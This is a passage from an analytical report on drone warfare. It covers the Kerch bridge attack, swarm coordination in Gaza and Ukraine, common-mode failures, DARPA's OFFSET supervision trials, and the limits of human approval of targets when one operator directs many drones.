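The number of drones alone does not explain the collapse well. Moscow's counts cover many regions, and drones shot down far from Crimea did not help saturate the guns and missiles around the bridge. Moscow also counted 1,214 drones on the night before 29 October and 1,198 on the night before 13 November, and the bridge survived both attacks, although Ukraine may not have aimed at it then. There were also more drones in October as a whole than in November, about 19,000 compared with 15,800.

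The order of the attacks probably mattered more. In the saturation example, if the attacker first destroyed half the launchers, the defenders could engage only 40 drones instead of 80, and 64 of 100 attacking drones would get through instead of 28. Getting 64 through the intact defence would take 136 drones. Destroying launchers also helps every later attack until the defender replaces them, while extra drones help only on the night they fly.

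Numbers still mattered, because Ukraine needed many drones to wear the defences down. Oleg Rogynskyy, whose company UForce makes the sea drones, told Krudy that cheap systems had weakened Crimea's defences enough for Ukrainian weapons to reach the bridge. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim fits the published sequence of events. That account comes mainly from Zelensky and the Ukrainian services, who have their own reasons to present the attack as carefully planned.

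The mix of weapons on the last night may also have helped. Altman notes that drones and missiles are harder to defend against when they have different flight profiles and come from several directions at once. A crew busy with slow drones has less time for a cruise missile, and one saving ammunition for missiles may let a drone past.

Where a warhead hits, and whether the structure is already damaged, may matter as much as the warhead's weight. The Flamingo carries a 2,500-pound warhead, compared with at most 88 pounds for the Sichen, a long-range drone that *These Are The Weapons Ukraine Used To Drop The Kerch Bridge* (Newdick, 2026) lists among the 11 types in the operation. But if Zelensky's account is right, the Flamingos were used against the railway section, which is still standing, and drones brought down the road section. The underwater charge of 2025 was about as heavy as a Flamingo's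 warhead, and it did not bring the bridge down either. Without an engineering study of the wreckage, it is hard to say more about why the road section fell.

The attack also provides little evidence about autonomy. A bridge does not move, so the weapons did not have to search for it. Zelensky said the Flamingo's communications link had worked "until the very last seconds", which suggests a person was still guiding or at least watching it.

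### Attack or defence

Some analysts expect cheap drones to favour attackers in general, but Zachary Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* argues that the net effect depends on which uses of autonomy matter most. Masses of cheap drones might destroy air defences and open the way for crewed aircraft, but autonomy also improves those defences. Kallenborn thinks defenders may have a price advantage, since their weapons need not travel far and can work in familiar surroundings. Unreliable software may also favour defenders, who have more control over the surroundings and can use them to confuse the attacker's machines. However, a government that risks fewer of its own people may find it easier to start a war.

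Ukraine's experience in early 2026 supports the argument about price. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) compares weekly launches and interceptions through the year. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, Ukrainian interceptors brought many of them down, and Russian launches then fell noticeably. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that saturation works only until the defender builds interceptors cheap enough to fire in the same numbers.

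But the gap between launches and interceptions widened again from June, when the jets arrived. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate them. Ukraine took about six months from the first large jet attacks to reach an 80% interception rate against the jets, and people died in the meantime. Fenbert cites United Nations figures that civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95% higher than a year earlier, though ballistic missiles and other weapons contributed to that.

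Defences do adapt, as the sceptics argue, and Russia has had to give up much of the low cost that made the Geran attractive. The attacker still has an advantage in timing, because it chooses when and where to first use a new weapon, while the defender has to protect every city and power station until a countermeasure is ready. Russia has the same problem when it defends against Ukrainian attacks, because it has to guard refineries and factories across a much larger country.

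Mass production also creates a risk for both sides, because one weakness can affect every weapon of the same type. Ukraine's acoustic sensors could track any Geran-2 by the sound of its piston engine. The jet-powered Gerans then outran Ukraine's cheap interceptors, nearly all of which had the same top speed. Using 11 types of weapon, as Ukraine did against the bridge, makes supply and training harder, but a defence that works against one type is less likely to stop them all.

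## Drones that coordinate with one another: Gaza and Ukraine

Drones in a swarm exchange information and adjust to one another in flight. Israel reported using swarms in Gaza in 2021, and Ukrainian units have used swarm software since 2024. The Ukrainian groups have been small, usually three drones and seldom more than ten, and people have generally chosen the targets. Russia launches hundreds of Geran drones at a time, but Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, does not count such raids as swarms. He says the drones fly some 200 kilometres and do not all arrive at once, which gives defenders time to react (quoted in Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*).

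### What coordination adds

If ten drones each pick one of ten trucks at random, any given truck has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not being picked, so on average the drones cover about 65% of the trucks. Covering 95% this way would take 29 drones, while ten that divide the trucks among themselves cover all of them.

A planner could also assign each drone a truck before launch, so that the drones need no contact with one another. Coordination in flight is more useful when the plan goes wrong. Suppose that 12 drones attack the ten trucks and that defenders have a one-in-five chance of shooting down each drone before it arrives. Under a fixed plan, two trucks are each assigned a second drone, and the attack hits 8.3 trucks on average. If the surviving drones can divide up the trucks again, they hit an average of 9.3. With only ten drones, the average is eight either way, but the survivors of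 a swarm can switch to the most important trucks.

Either one computer or all the drones together can divide up the targets. Under central control, a computer on the ground or on a lead drone collects what every drone has found and uses it to assign targets. People can check or stop the attack in one place, but the drones stop working together if an enemy destroys that computer or cuts its links. Under distributed control, every drone keeps a copy of the target list and applies the same rules to it, so the group can lose any member and carry on. But the copies have to match. If two drones lose contact, both may attack the same truck, and the group moves closer to choosing targets at random.

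Serhii Kupriienko, founder of the Ukrainian-American software company Swarmer, counts only distributed swarms as swarms. In Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026), he defines a swarm as a group whose members know everything about one another and can make decisions without a leader. Giving each drone its own order and a time limit is "just, micromanagement", according to an interview on the podcast The Vertical Space.

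### Gaza, 2021

During Israel's 11-day war with Hamas in May 2021, a new Israeli unit flew groups of small quadcopters over Gaza to look for hidden rocket launchers. United With Israel, citing the Israeli outlet Walla News, reported that the army did this dozens of times and gave each group its own area to watch. The news digest Daily Alert carried a report that the unit carried out more than 30 missions against dozens of hidden targets, and that the drones then assessed the damage. According to Defense Update, the drones shared a network and had different jobs, such as watching streets, searching inside buildings and attacking.

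It is less clear how much the drones did by themselves. Legal Insurrection's *Israel Deployed Artificial Intel-Driven Drone Swarms to Spot Terrorist Targets* (2021) quotes The Times of Israel as saying that the army used the drones to spot rocket launches and attack the launch sites, but that this was a "limited" taste of the technology. Daily Alert's account also describes ground troops using the system to direct airstrikes. Some of the targets credited to the swarm may therefore have been found by the drones but destroyed by other weapons.

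A RealClearDefense article, which the French aerospace group NAE excerpted, calls this a true swarm whose members made collective decisions, though it also says that little is known about the event. A shared network would make collective decisions possible, but several crews could also use one to watch each other's video and agree by voice who goes where.

There are also fewer independent sources than there are reports. Defense Update and Daily Alert use nearly the same words, and both date the first use to 6 May, four days before the war began. The army kept the operation secret during the fighting and released the details itself. Fox News repeated New Scientist's suggestion that this may have been the first drone swarm used in combat, but UAS Vision reported that the Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar was not sure it was. His doubt seems reasonable, because the unit's commander described Gaza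 as a trial run for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the drones' manufacturer, Elbit, was still helping to refine the system during the campaign.

### Swarmer's small groups

The evidence from Ukraine is more detailed because soldiers and the software company Swarmer have described particular missions. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used swarms in attacks for much of the past year. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces much of the report. An officer said their unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that others had used up to eight. Swarmer had tested it with 25.

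In a typical attack on a Russian trench, a reconnaissance drone flies with two drones carrying small bombs. The operator gives them an area to search for an enemy position and the command to engage once it is found. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the software decides which of them drops its bombs and when. If one runs low on battery, another can take its place.

The division of work between people and Swarmer's software has changed. Alex Fink, who runs the company's US business, told investors in May 2026 that in early missions the software flew the drones to the target area and back, but a pilot took control for the shot. In most missions now, an operator watches the reconnaissance video and marks the targets on a screen, and the software assigns an attack drone to each. Fink says in MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026) that the software makes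 this choice because the drones in the area have better information about which of them is most likely to hit. The groups grew from three drones to between eight and ten.

If the operator marks each target, the drones are semi-autonomous under the US definition, however they divide the work. The trench attack is harder to classify because the Journal's description fits two cases. If the operator recognises the trench in the video, a person has selected the target, but if the software recognises it anywhere in the search area, the drones have selected it themselves.

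Swarmer's two leaders also describe the human role differently. Fink told the news agency AFP, in Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026), that nobody can yet trust the technology to decide "what's a valid target". In Kryzhanivska's article, Kupriienko gives an example that leaves more to the software. A commander sends ten drones to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a designated area, and is responsible for making sure that no civilians are there. Kupriienko compares this to a "kill box", an area that artillery may fire into on the same condition.

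The comparison with artillery works for responsibility, since someone chose the area in both cases, but it works less well for what that person knows. A battery commander knows roughly where the shells will land, while the commander of the drones does not know which objects they will target, and they could target a tractor that enters the area after launch. However, the drones might do far less damage to everything else there than a barrage of rockets would.

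### How many missions were swarms

Swarmer's mission count is much larger than the officer's experience would suggest. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations, and by May 2026 the company claimed more than 100,000 across nearly 50 units. If each of those units had used swarms about a hundred times, as the officer's had, the total would be about 5,000.

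Much of the gap comes from how the company counts missions. It includes those flown by drones that carried its operating system, "at varying degrees of autonomy". Fink told investors that the basic system Swarmer sells provides encryption, messaging and video but no autonomy, so a flight by a single piloted drone could count as a mission. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Swarmer (2026) still gave the figure as more than 100,000, so either growth has slowed or the company has stopped updating the number. Its first-quarter revenue was $20,325, although it says that revenue lags well behind use.

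Ukrainian officials are more cautious than Swarmer. Pavlenko said in July 2026 that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". Pavlenko was talking about software that coordinates a strike without an operator, whereas an operator marks the targets in most of Swarmer's missions, so this does not necessarily contradict the Journal's officer. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP in May that swarms were still in testing. Yaroslav Azhnyuk called them "totally overhyped", but he heads The Fourth Law, a drone-autonomy company with its own approach to promote.

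Kupriienko says one swarm can now include up to 690 drones, but the combat groups Swarmer has described contain only three to ten. Groups that small provide little evidence of whether a swarm can overwhelm a strong air defence. So far their main benefit has been that missions need fewer people. Defense One reports that Swarmer's software cut the crew for a mission from nine to three: a navigator, a planner and a drone operator. If the mission involved three drones, the crew fell from three people per drone to one, which is useful but far from one person commanding hundreds.

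### Cargo drones with a pilot at the end

Ukraine also uses drones controlled as a group to carry supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) described a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for the whole group that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator sees them all in one interface, switches between them with a click, and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

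A person probably helps most at the end of the flight, because someone has to find the right trench and see whether it is safe to drop the load. But one person can fly only one drone by hand at a time. If each drone needs three minutes, ten deliveries take half an hour, and the drones have to arrive at intervals. That is fine for water and ammunition but would be a serious drawback in an attack that depended on ten drones arriving together.

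The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system. It does not give the number of deliveries or say whether the battalion also received more drones, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the software. Its description also does not mention the drones dividing tasks among themselves or taking over from lost drones, so they are controlled as a group but are not clearly a swarm. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Russian industry source who said that Russian forces had tested similar software in combat, which lets an operator switch between several first-person-view attack drones.

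The ministry calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare because they do not use satellite navigation. But it also says they use secure communications to stay oriented, and an operator who takes over at the end needs a radio link too.

### Dependence on links

A swarm can need less contact with its operator than the same number of piloted drones, but its members must communicate with one another. Their messages may be short, such as a drone's position and the target it has selected, and nearby drones may be close enough to receive each other's signals through jamming that would block those of a distant operator. However, the number of possible connections rises from 45 among ten drones to 4,950 among 100, so the drones in a large swarm cannot all constantly share all their information with one another.

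A shared link that works for one boat can fail for a fleet without any enemy action. During a US Navy test off California in August 2025, an outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift for almost an hour, according to documents reported by Reuters in Marine Link (2026). The Navy also found that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to Wilkins in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*.

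Engineers can make a swarm harder to jam by letting drones relay messages for one another and by fitting jam-resistant radios. Swarmer is adding such radios from the Ukrainian company HIMERA. Jamming can still succeed, so designers also have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact. If it keeps its last assigned target, the attack continues, but no other drone takes the place of one that is lost. If it looks for a new target alone, it may choose one that another drone has already hit. If it returns home, an enemy can defeat the swarm by jamming it.

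People lose some control even when the links work. Kupriienko says that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". This overstates the problem for the groups now in use, since an operator might still order all the drones to hold. But probably nobody could correct ten drones one by one during a fast attack.

*The robots are coming* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes how an operator called Sherstyuk supervised a drone attack. He marked targets on a map and sent out two reconnaissance drones, two bombers and a small drone to check the damage. Once the bombers had found their targets, he approved the attack, then chatted with his son on the phone while the drones carried it out. He would have had difficulty noticing if a civilian had walked up to the target after he gave his approval.

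### Faults that appear only in groups

A drone that works well alone can cause trouble when it operates with others. In a US Navy test described by Jeans, a software problem stalled one drone boat, and another ran into its side, jumped over the deck and fell back into the water. The stall alone would have been a nuisance, but the second boat did not respond to it in time, and testing either boat alone would not have revealed that failure.

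In the best-documented failure of a large drone group, a light show operator launched 500 small drones over Melbourne's harbour on 14 July 2023 and lost 427 of them in the water. The drones did not coordinate in flight, although the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) calls them a swarm. Each followed its own timed route, as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and had no sensors to avoid them, so the system depended on every drone being in the right place at the right time.

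The night before, the crew had successfully tested ten of the drones in a short hover at ten metres. The show itself collapsed in less than three minutes. Within 15 seconds of the first take-off, 45 drones reported errors, mostly because they were out of position. The group automatically flew on into winds of more than twice the published limit, where drones collided and strayed out of the permitted area. The pilot's first order to hold position failed because no drones had been selected on the screen. The second order reached every drone still connected, but within about a minute the control computer lost contact with almost 400 of them.

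The crew could not have predicted this from their small test, partly because it was too low and too short, and partly because each of the ten drones had far fewer neighbours to hit. The control computer displayed the wind speed throughout, but the pilot did not know this, and the computer gave no warning when the wind passed the limit. The operator now sends up single drones to measure the wind first, uses two approved pilots and has set several points at which the crew can stop a launch. The test flights and stopping points would be difficult to use in an attack, because a test flight could alert the enemy and there may be no safe place to stop.

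Drones that share information can also spread mistakes. Suppose that each of ten drones has a 1% chance of mistaking something harmless for a target during a mission. If the whole group attacks whenever any one drone reports a target, the chance of a false attack rises to nearly 10%. Requiring two drones to agree cuts it to about 0.4% if their errors are independent. But two drones with the same camera and software, looking at the same decoy, will probably make the same error. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had a similar problem when their radars produced matching false tracks.

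Kupriienko accepts that one error could set off a chain of bad decisions. Swarmer borrows testing methods from self-driving cars to reduce errors and trace each one to its cause. These methods should help with faults that testers have seen before, but less so against an enemy actively looking for new ones. Drones that explode on impact also leave little to examine. Simulations let developers try thousands of group attacks cheaply, but only with the weather, terrain and enemy tricks that somebody thought to include.

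### Why twenty identical drones are not twenty chances

The wind in Melbourne affected all 500 drones at once. If the drones had failed independently, each with a 1% chance, the operator would have expected to lose about five. Common-mode failures, in which a single cause affects many drones, undermine one of the main arguments for using large numbers of drones.

Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of hitting its target. If twenty drones attack and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them miss is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Now suppose that on one mission in ten, something such as a new kind of camouflage defeats the software in every drone. All twenty then miss, so the chance of complete failure is at least 10%, about 100,000 times higher.

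If q is the chance of a failure that affects every drone, p is each drone's chance of success otherwise, and n is the number of drones, the chance that every drone misses is q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding drones reduces only the second term. In this example, twenty identical drones are about as likely to all miss as three or four independent ones, and sending another twenty would barely reduce that chance.

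A shared error can also do more harm than many separate ones. A tired pilot who mistakes an ambulance for a military truck sends one drone at it. If the swarm's recognition software makes that mistake, every drone that sees a similar ambulance may attack it, and because the swarm assigns each drone a different target, the drones may hit several ambulances.

A software update can carry the same fault to every drone in a fleet. In late October 2026 the German drone maker Quantum Systems discovered that hackers had put malicious code on its internal update server, disguised as a new version of its mission-planning software. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that the code reached servers of the German armed forces and other customers before an inspection found it. It did not reach any drones, and the company says that operators were never at risk. Even so, the German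 forces temporarily grounded every drone they had from that maker. The precaution was sensible, but it took the whole fleet out of use because of a suspected fault.

Installing updates on a few drones first would limit this danger but would leave the rest without a fix they may need urgently. Another remedy is to mix different types of drone. Kupriienko argues for running Swarmer's software on many types because an enemy can bring down a drone more easily if it knows what kind to expect. That protects against a weakness in one airframe or motor, but every drone would still run the same coordination software. Using several recognition programs would help too, although programs trained on the same pictures may miss the same things.

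Using different kinds of machines together introduces its own faults. The two boats that collided in the Navy's test came from rival companies, and each new combination of machines needs testing. A person who marks the targets can catch some of the mistakes shared by machines running the same software, but only while the video link works and the person has time to look.

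## DARPA's OFFSET trials: how many robots one person can supervise

The time a person has to look at each target depends partly on how many machines that person supervises. From 2017 to 2021, the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested how many robots one person could supervise in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In the last trial, one operator directed 174 robots in a mock town. This is good evidence that one person can move a large swarm around, but much weaker evidence that that person could control what it attacks.

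### A town full of printed tags

DARPA's programme summary, *OFFSET*, describes small infantry units using 250 or more small aircraft and ground robots in cities. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete system for this. They tested their systems in six increasingly complex field experiments, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The last took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, in a training town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings.

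Both teams used cheap robots. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the Raytheon team wanted at least 250 robots for the last trial but had only 183, none of which cost more than $3,900. Northrop Grumman brought 274.

Printed tags on walls, roofs and boxes, similar to QR codes, represented things such as civilians, enemy fighters, bombs and pieces of intelligence. Some had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a robot that came too close, and a robot with the right pretend weapon could neutralise the tag. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who worked on the Northrop Grumman system, counted 1,901 tags at Fort Campbell, of which only 26 could change (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

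### Calling plays

Neither team's operator steered the robots. In an Oregon State University press release, Julie Adams, a roboticist on the Raytheon team, compared the job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small changes to it.

The Raytheon team's commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots as icons. To search a building, the commander could point at it and choose a tactic called "Surveil". Software then picked the nearest suitable drones, four to inspect the walls and one to inspect the roof, and each drone planned its own route. The team also prepared whole missions in advance, which the commander could start one phase at a time. On 16 November, eight commands from one of these plans sent out most of the swarm.

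Northrop Grumman's operator drew on a map with a mouse, marking areas to search, routes to follow and no-go zones around trees missing from the map. One opening plan deployed every available robot using only nine tactics and 14 drawn shapes.

Group commands make large swarms possible because each extra robot need not add to the operator's work. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, found that workload could stay constant as swarms grew if people had suitable group controls. But the operator also knows less about how the robots do the job. In a swarm that can reorganise itself, people do not manage the communication between machines, according to *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army research article.

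### How hard the commanders worked

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied two commanders at Fort Campbell during 12 shifts, four of which used only simulated robots because of rain. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, while other sensors recorded speech and noise. Software used these data to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

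The software classified the commanders as overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%), but Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are fair, because overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts but was usually brief.

The average also understates the workload in the busiest periods. On 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team launched as many robots as it could, one commander was in overload for 16% of the first 35 minutes. A commander in combat would probably have the most decisions to make in periods like this, so the 16% figure is more informative than the 3% average.

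The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when almost nothing was flying. The radio network kept failing, and the team had restarted the system with just 30 simulated robots. Later in that shift, some older drones began falling in strong wind, and the commander could not order the rest back until the system had recovered their positions. Handling a few malfunctioning robots seems to have been harder than supervising many working ones.

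The commanders' accounts are consistent with this. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick them one by one. In one shift, the commander had to launch only the simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, while colleagues stood among the real drones. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders even though position data arrived at least half a minute late, which the commander described as "flying blind."

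### How far to trust the result

The workload estimates are rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the effort of watching the display using an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. One commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed much of the time, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress may have made some estimates too high by raising the commanders' heart rates, and the commanders generally rated their workload lower than the software's estimates. The true share of time in overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

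The study also measured the commanders' effort, which may be low even when they overlook a problem. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but do not report how often the commanders missed something or gave a wrong order. Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week, so an ordinary soldier would probably find the job harder.

The "100 robots" in the title included simulated ones. On 16 November the team had 91 real robots ready and sent out 74 of them, many of them more than once. Counting 30 simulated robots, the commander reached a total of 103 over the whole shift. The commander handled the simulated drones through the same display, but they do not get in one another's way or break down.

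Northrop Grumman's figure of 174 included only real robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But the operator worked with a commander who made the plan, an engineer who monitored the network and the robots' health, and a field officer with eight or nine support staff. The whole team had about 13 robots per person. That is far more than in Ukraine, where a single first-person-view drone can require three to six people, but below the ratio of more than 150 to one that Taranta and colleagues advertise. They expect better hardware to reduce the need for support staff.

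Most of those robots were also scouting. In later phases of the mission, the swarm was supposed to isolate its targets and raid buildings. Northrop Grumman's ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to go through doors, so the team took part mainly in the reconnaissance phase.

### What the trials left out

Nobody shot at the robots or jammed them, though the Raytheon team's network often failed even without jamming. The tags, which real people would not carry, also made recognition very easy. At Northrop Grumman's trials, a robot could read an outer tag from a distance to detect a person, and an inner tag to identify that person as hostile, friendly or harmless.

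Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software that had to recognise real objects would make more errors, and that checking them could increase the commander's workload. Live video might help, but in earlier trials the team had found the pictures poor and the connection unreliable. Inside buildings the robots had no connection at all.

No decision in the trials could kill anyone. Robots matched each tag to a list and could respond automatically, so commanders did not have to study a picture of each person before an attack. The workload figures therefore cover moving and coordinating a swarm, but not judging its targets.

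### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots one person can supervise effectively *fan-out*. Taranta and colleagues trace the measure to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

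Suppose a robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention. During those 90 seconds the operator can attend to nine other robots, so the fan-out is ten. Earlier research found that one person could command eight to 12 robots at once, depending on the circumstances.

The OFFSET teams overcame this limit by giving orders to groups of robots. If a group of ten robots needs ten seconds of attention and can then work alone for 90 seconds, the same operator can supervise ten groups, or 100 robots.

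The formula is optimistic because it assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator can switch between them instantly. Both OFFSET commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, and one mentioned the effort of refocusing on the display afterwards. If refocusing takes five seconds, interaction time in the first example rises to 15 seconds and fan-out falls from ten to seven.

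Adding robots can also reduce the time each can be left alone. Brown and Adams studied how the Raytheon team's robots blocked one another, especially around the launch area. Because the robots' satellite positions could be wrong by up to five metres, they had to keep well apart. A blocked drone hovered and used up its battery while it looked for another route. The commander could "nudge" stuck robots or give them new orders, which took more attention. If crowding halved the neglect time in the example to 45 seconds, fan-out would fall again, from seven to four.

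Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, varies too widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour for a universal number to be practical.

### Thirty targets, ten minutes

Group commands save time because the operator can ignore the differences between robots, but a person approving an attack is supposed to look at the particular target. If a swarm finds 30 possible targets and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each, the decisions take ten minutes. In that time, a truck travelling at 30 km/h could move five kilometres. Many of the drones in OFFSET could fly for only ten to 20 minutes on one battery.

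Better autopilots do not solve this, because they lengthen neglect time without shortening the 20 seconds. Adding robots makes it worse, because they find more possible targets. In one of Northrop Grumman's runs, 100 robots detected about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes. At 20 seconds each, judging them all would take one person three hours and 20 minutes. Most would not be targets, but in a real town a person or software would have to work out which ones were. Even if software forwarded only one in 20, judging those 30 would take up half of the person's time.

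If the person spent only five seconds on each target, 30 decisions would take two and a half minutes, but there would be little time to notice that the software was wrong, and automation bias would make it tempting to approve whatever it suggested. An army could also assign three people, who would need three minutes and 20 seconds working separately, but this would use some of the manpower the swarm was meant to save, and they would have to coordinate. When the two OFFSET commanders shared a swarm in the final shift, one found the work easier, but the other found it harder because they had to keep each other informed.

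### Ways to approve less

If an army wants a swarm to attack faster than people can approve each target, it has to give up some control, but it can choose which kind of control to give up.

A person can approve targets in groups. If the 30 targets are vehicles in three columns, a person who spends a minute on each column finishes in three minutes. US policy would still treat this as human selection if each column counts as a specific target group. However, the person does not check each vehicle, so an ambulance that has joined a column may be attacked with the rest. This approach works best when the group is easy to see and stays together, and badly when software has grouped objects that only look alike.

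A commander can instead set limits in advance, such as an area, a time window, the types of target and the number of attacks. This needs no decisions during the attack and still works if the radio link fails. But the commander no longer knows what the swarm will hit, and the limits may be out of date by the time it attacks. OFFSET's mission plans had a similar weakness even without weapons. One commander said that starting them took little effort, but that "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". The commander also said that the display offered no real way to change a plan when new threats appeared, which meant giving separate new orders.

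The weakest form of control during an attack is a veto, where the swarm attacks unless a person stops it. If all 30 targets appear at once and the swarm waits for a minute, a person who needs 20 seconds for each can examine three. The other 27 attacks go ahead unexamined, unless the person notices something wrong and stops the whole swarm. A veto also depends on a working link and up-to-date information. With position data half a minute old, as in the trial, a drone flying at 50 km/h would be about 400 metres from where the display showed it, and the order to stop might arrive after the explosion.

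A commander could combine these methods, for example by letting the swarm attack tanks in open country within set limits but personally approving every target near a building. That would focus human attention where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians, as long as the software can reliably tell the two situations apart. But DARPA designed OFFSET for cities, where nearly every target is near a building, so the combination would save little time there.

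### Research since OFFSET

Recent research suggests that an operator's workload does not depend only on the size of the swarm. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones, in which one drone disappeared, and asked them to name its colour and rate their workload. Compared with when the number of drones had stayed the same, people tended to find the task harder just after a slight decrease and no harder, or even easier, just after a slight increase. These effects faded when the number changed by eight or more, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

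If the pattern holds in combat, an operator whose swarm loses drones a few at a time may stay as strained as when the swarm was larger. But the differences were small, the participants were members of the public working online, and software could do the job of spotting missing drones. The researchers expect real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems. They also suggest that designers might use large, sudden changes in swarm size to "shock" operators out of leftover strain. That seems risky for someone who is about to approve an attack, especially as several participants said that such changes made them panic.

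In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of human-swarm teaming for a Dutch research project, Longo (2026) argues that humans in the loop must also be able to understand what the system does, challenge it and answer for it. Operators see information that software has filtered and ranked. In OFFSET, for example, the display showed only the most relevant tags unless the commander asked for more. An operator may therefore remain formally responsible without a practical chance to disagree, and Longo warns that "blame tends to land on the operator nearest the system".

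Longo also discusses systems that monitor operators' mental state and hand some of their tasks to the machine when they are overloaded. Adams's group had already built one, and it improved people's performance in a laboratory simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. It seems sensible to hand over navigation this way, but handing over target approval would remove human judgement just when the swarm was finding the most targets. A system could instead delay attacks until the operator caught up, though an enemy could then slow the swarm with decoys.

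## Fighter pilots with drone wingmen

The OFFSET commanders directed their swarm from the ground and had no other job. The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct armed drones while flying their own aircraft under enemy fire. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme has two such drones in production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril (the prototypes' names start with a Y, as in YFQ-42A). The first should enter service around the end of the decade, so nobody has used one in combat. Tests up to December 2026 showed that a pilot can give such a drone orders from the cockpit and that it can fire a missile on command. It is much less clear how well this would work with the radio link jammed and the pilot busy.

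### More missiles per pilot

The Congressional Research Service describes Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) as large jet-powered drones that could fight other aircraft, attack ground targets, carry out electronic warfare and gather intelligence. The Air Force expects them to enlarge its fighter fleet and protect pilots for less money than crewed fighters would cost. It intends to use them alongside its crewed fighters rather than as replacements. Its aircraft are 27.4 years old on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure*. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* links the programme to Pentagon worries that the United States might run short of missiles, pilots and aircraft in a long war with China.

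Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, hoped each drone would cost about a third as much as an F-35 fighter, or around $30 million or less, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. At those prices, $180 million buys either two F-35s or one F-35 and three drones. An F-35 carries four air-to-air missiles in its internal bays. If each drone carries two, the mixed group has ten missiles and the pair of F-35s has eight. The enemy also faces four aircraft instead of two, only one of which has a pilot aboard. If the Air Force is shorter of pilots than of money, it is better to compare missiles per pilot, which are ten for the mixed group and four for the pair of F-35s.

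Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, expects the drones to also take the most dangerous positions, at the leading edge of combat. The Vengeance can carry missiles in an internal bay, which makes it harder to detect on radar, while the Fury carries its weapons under the wings.

A person could direct the same drones from a distant control station, but that would require a long radio link. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from a US military research service, warns that China could disrupt the data that air operations depend on. A pilot flying nearby needs only a short link, which is harder to jam, and can check the drones' reports by radar and by eye. But a pilot close enough to command the drones may also be close enough for the enemy to shoot at, so teaming protects pilots better than sending them in alone but less well than keeping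 them at a distant control station.

### Orders instead of steering

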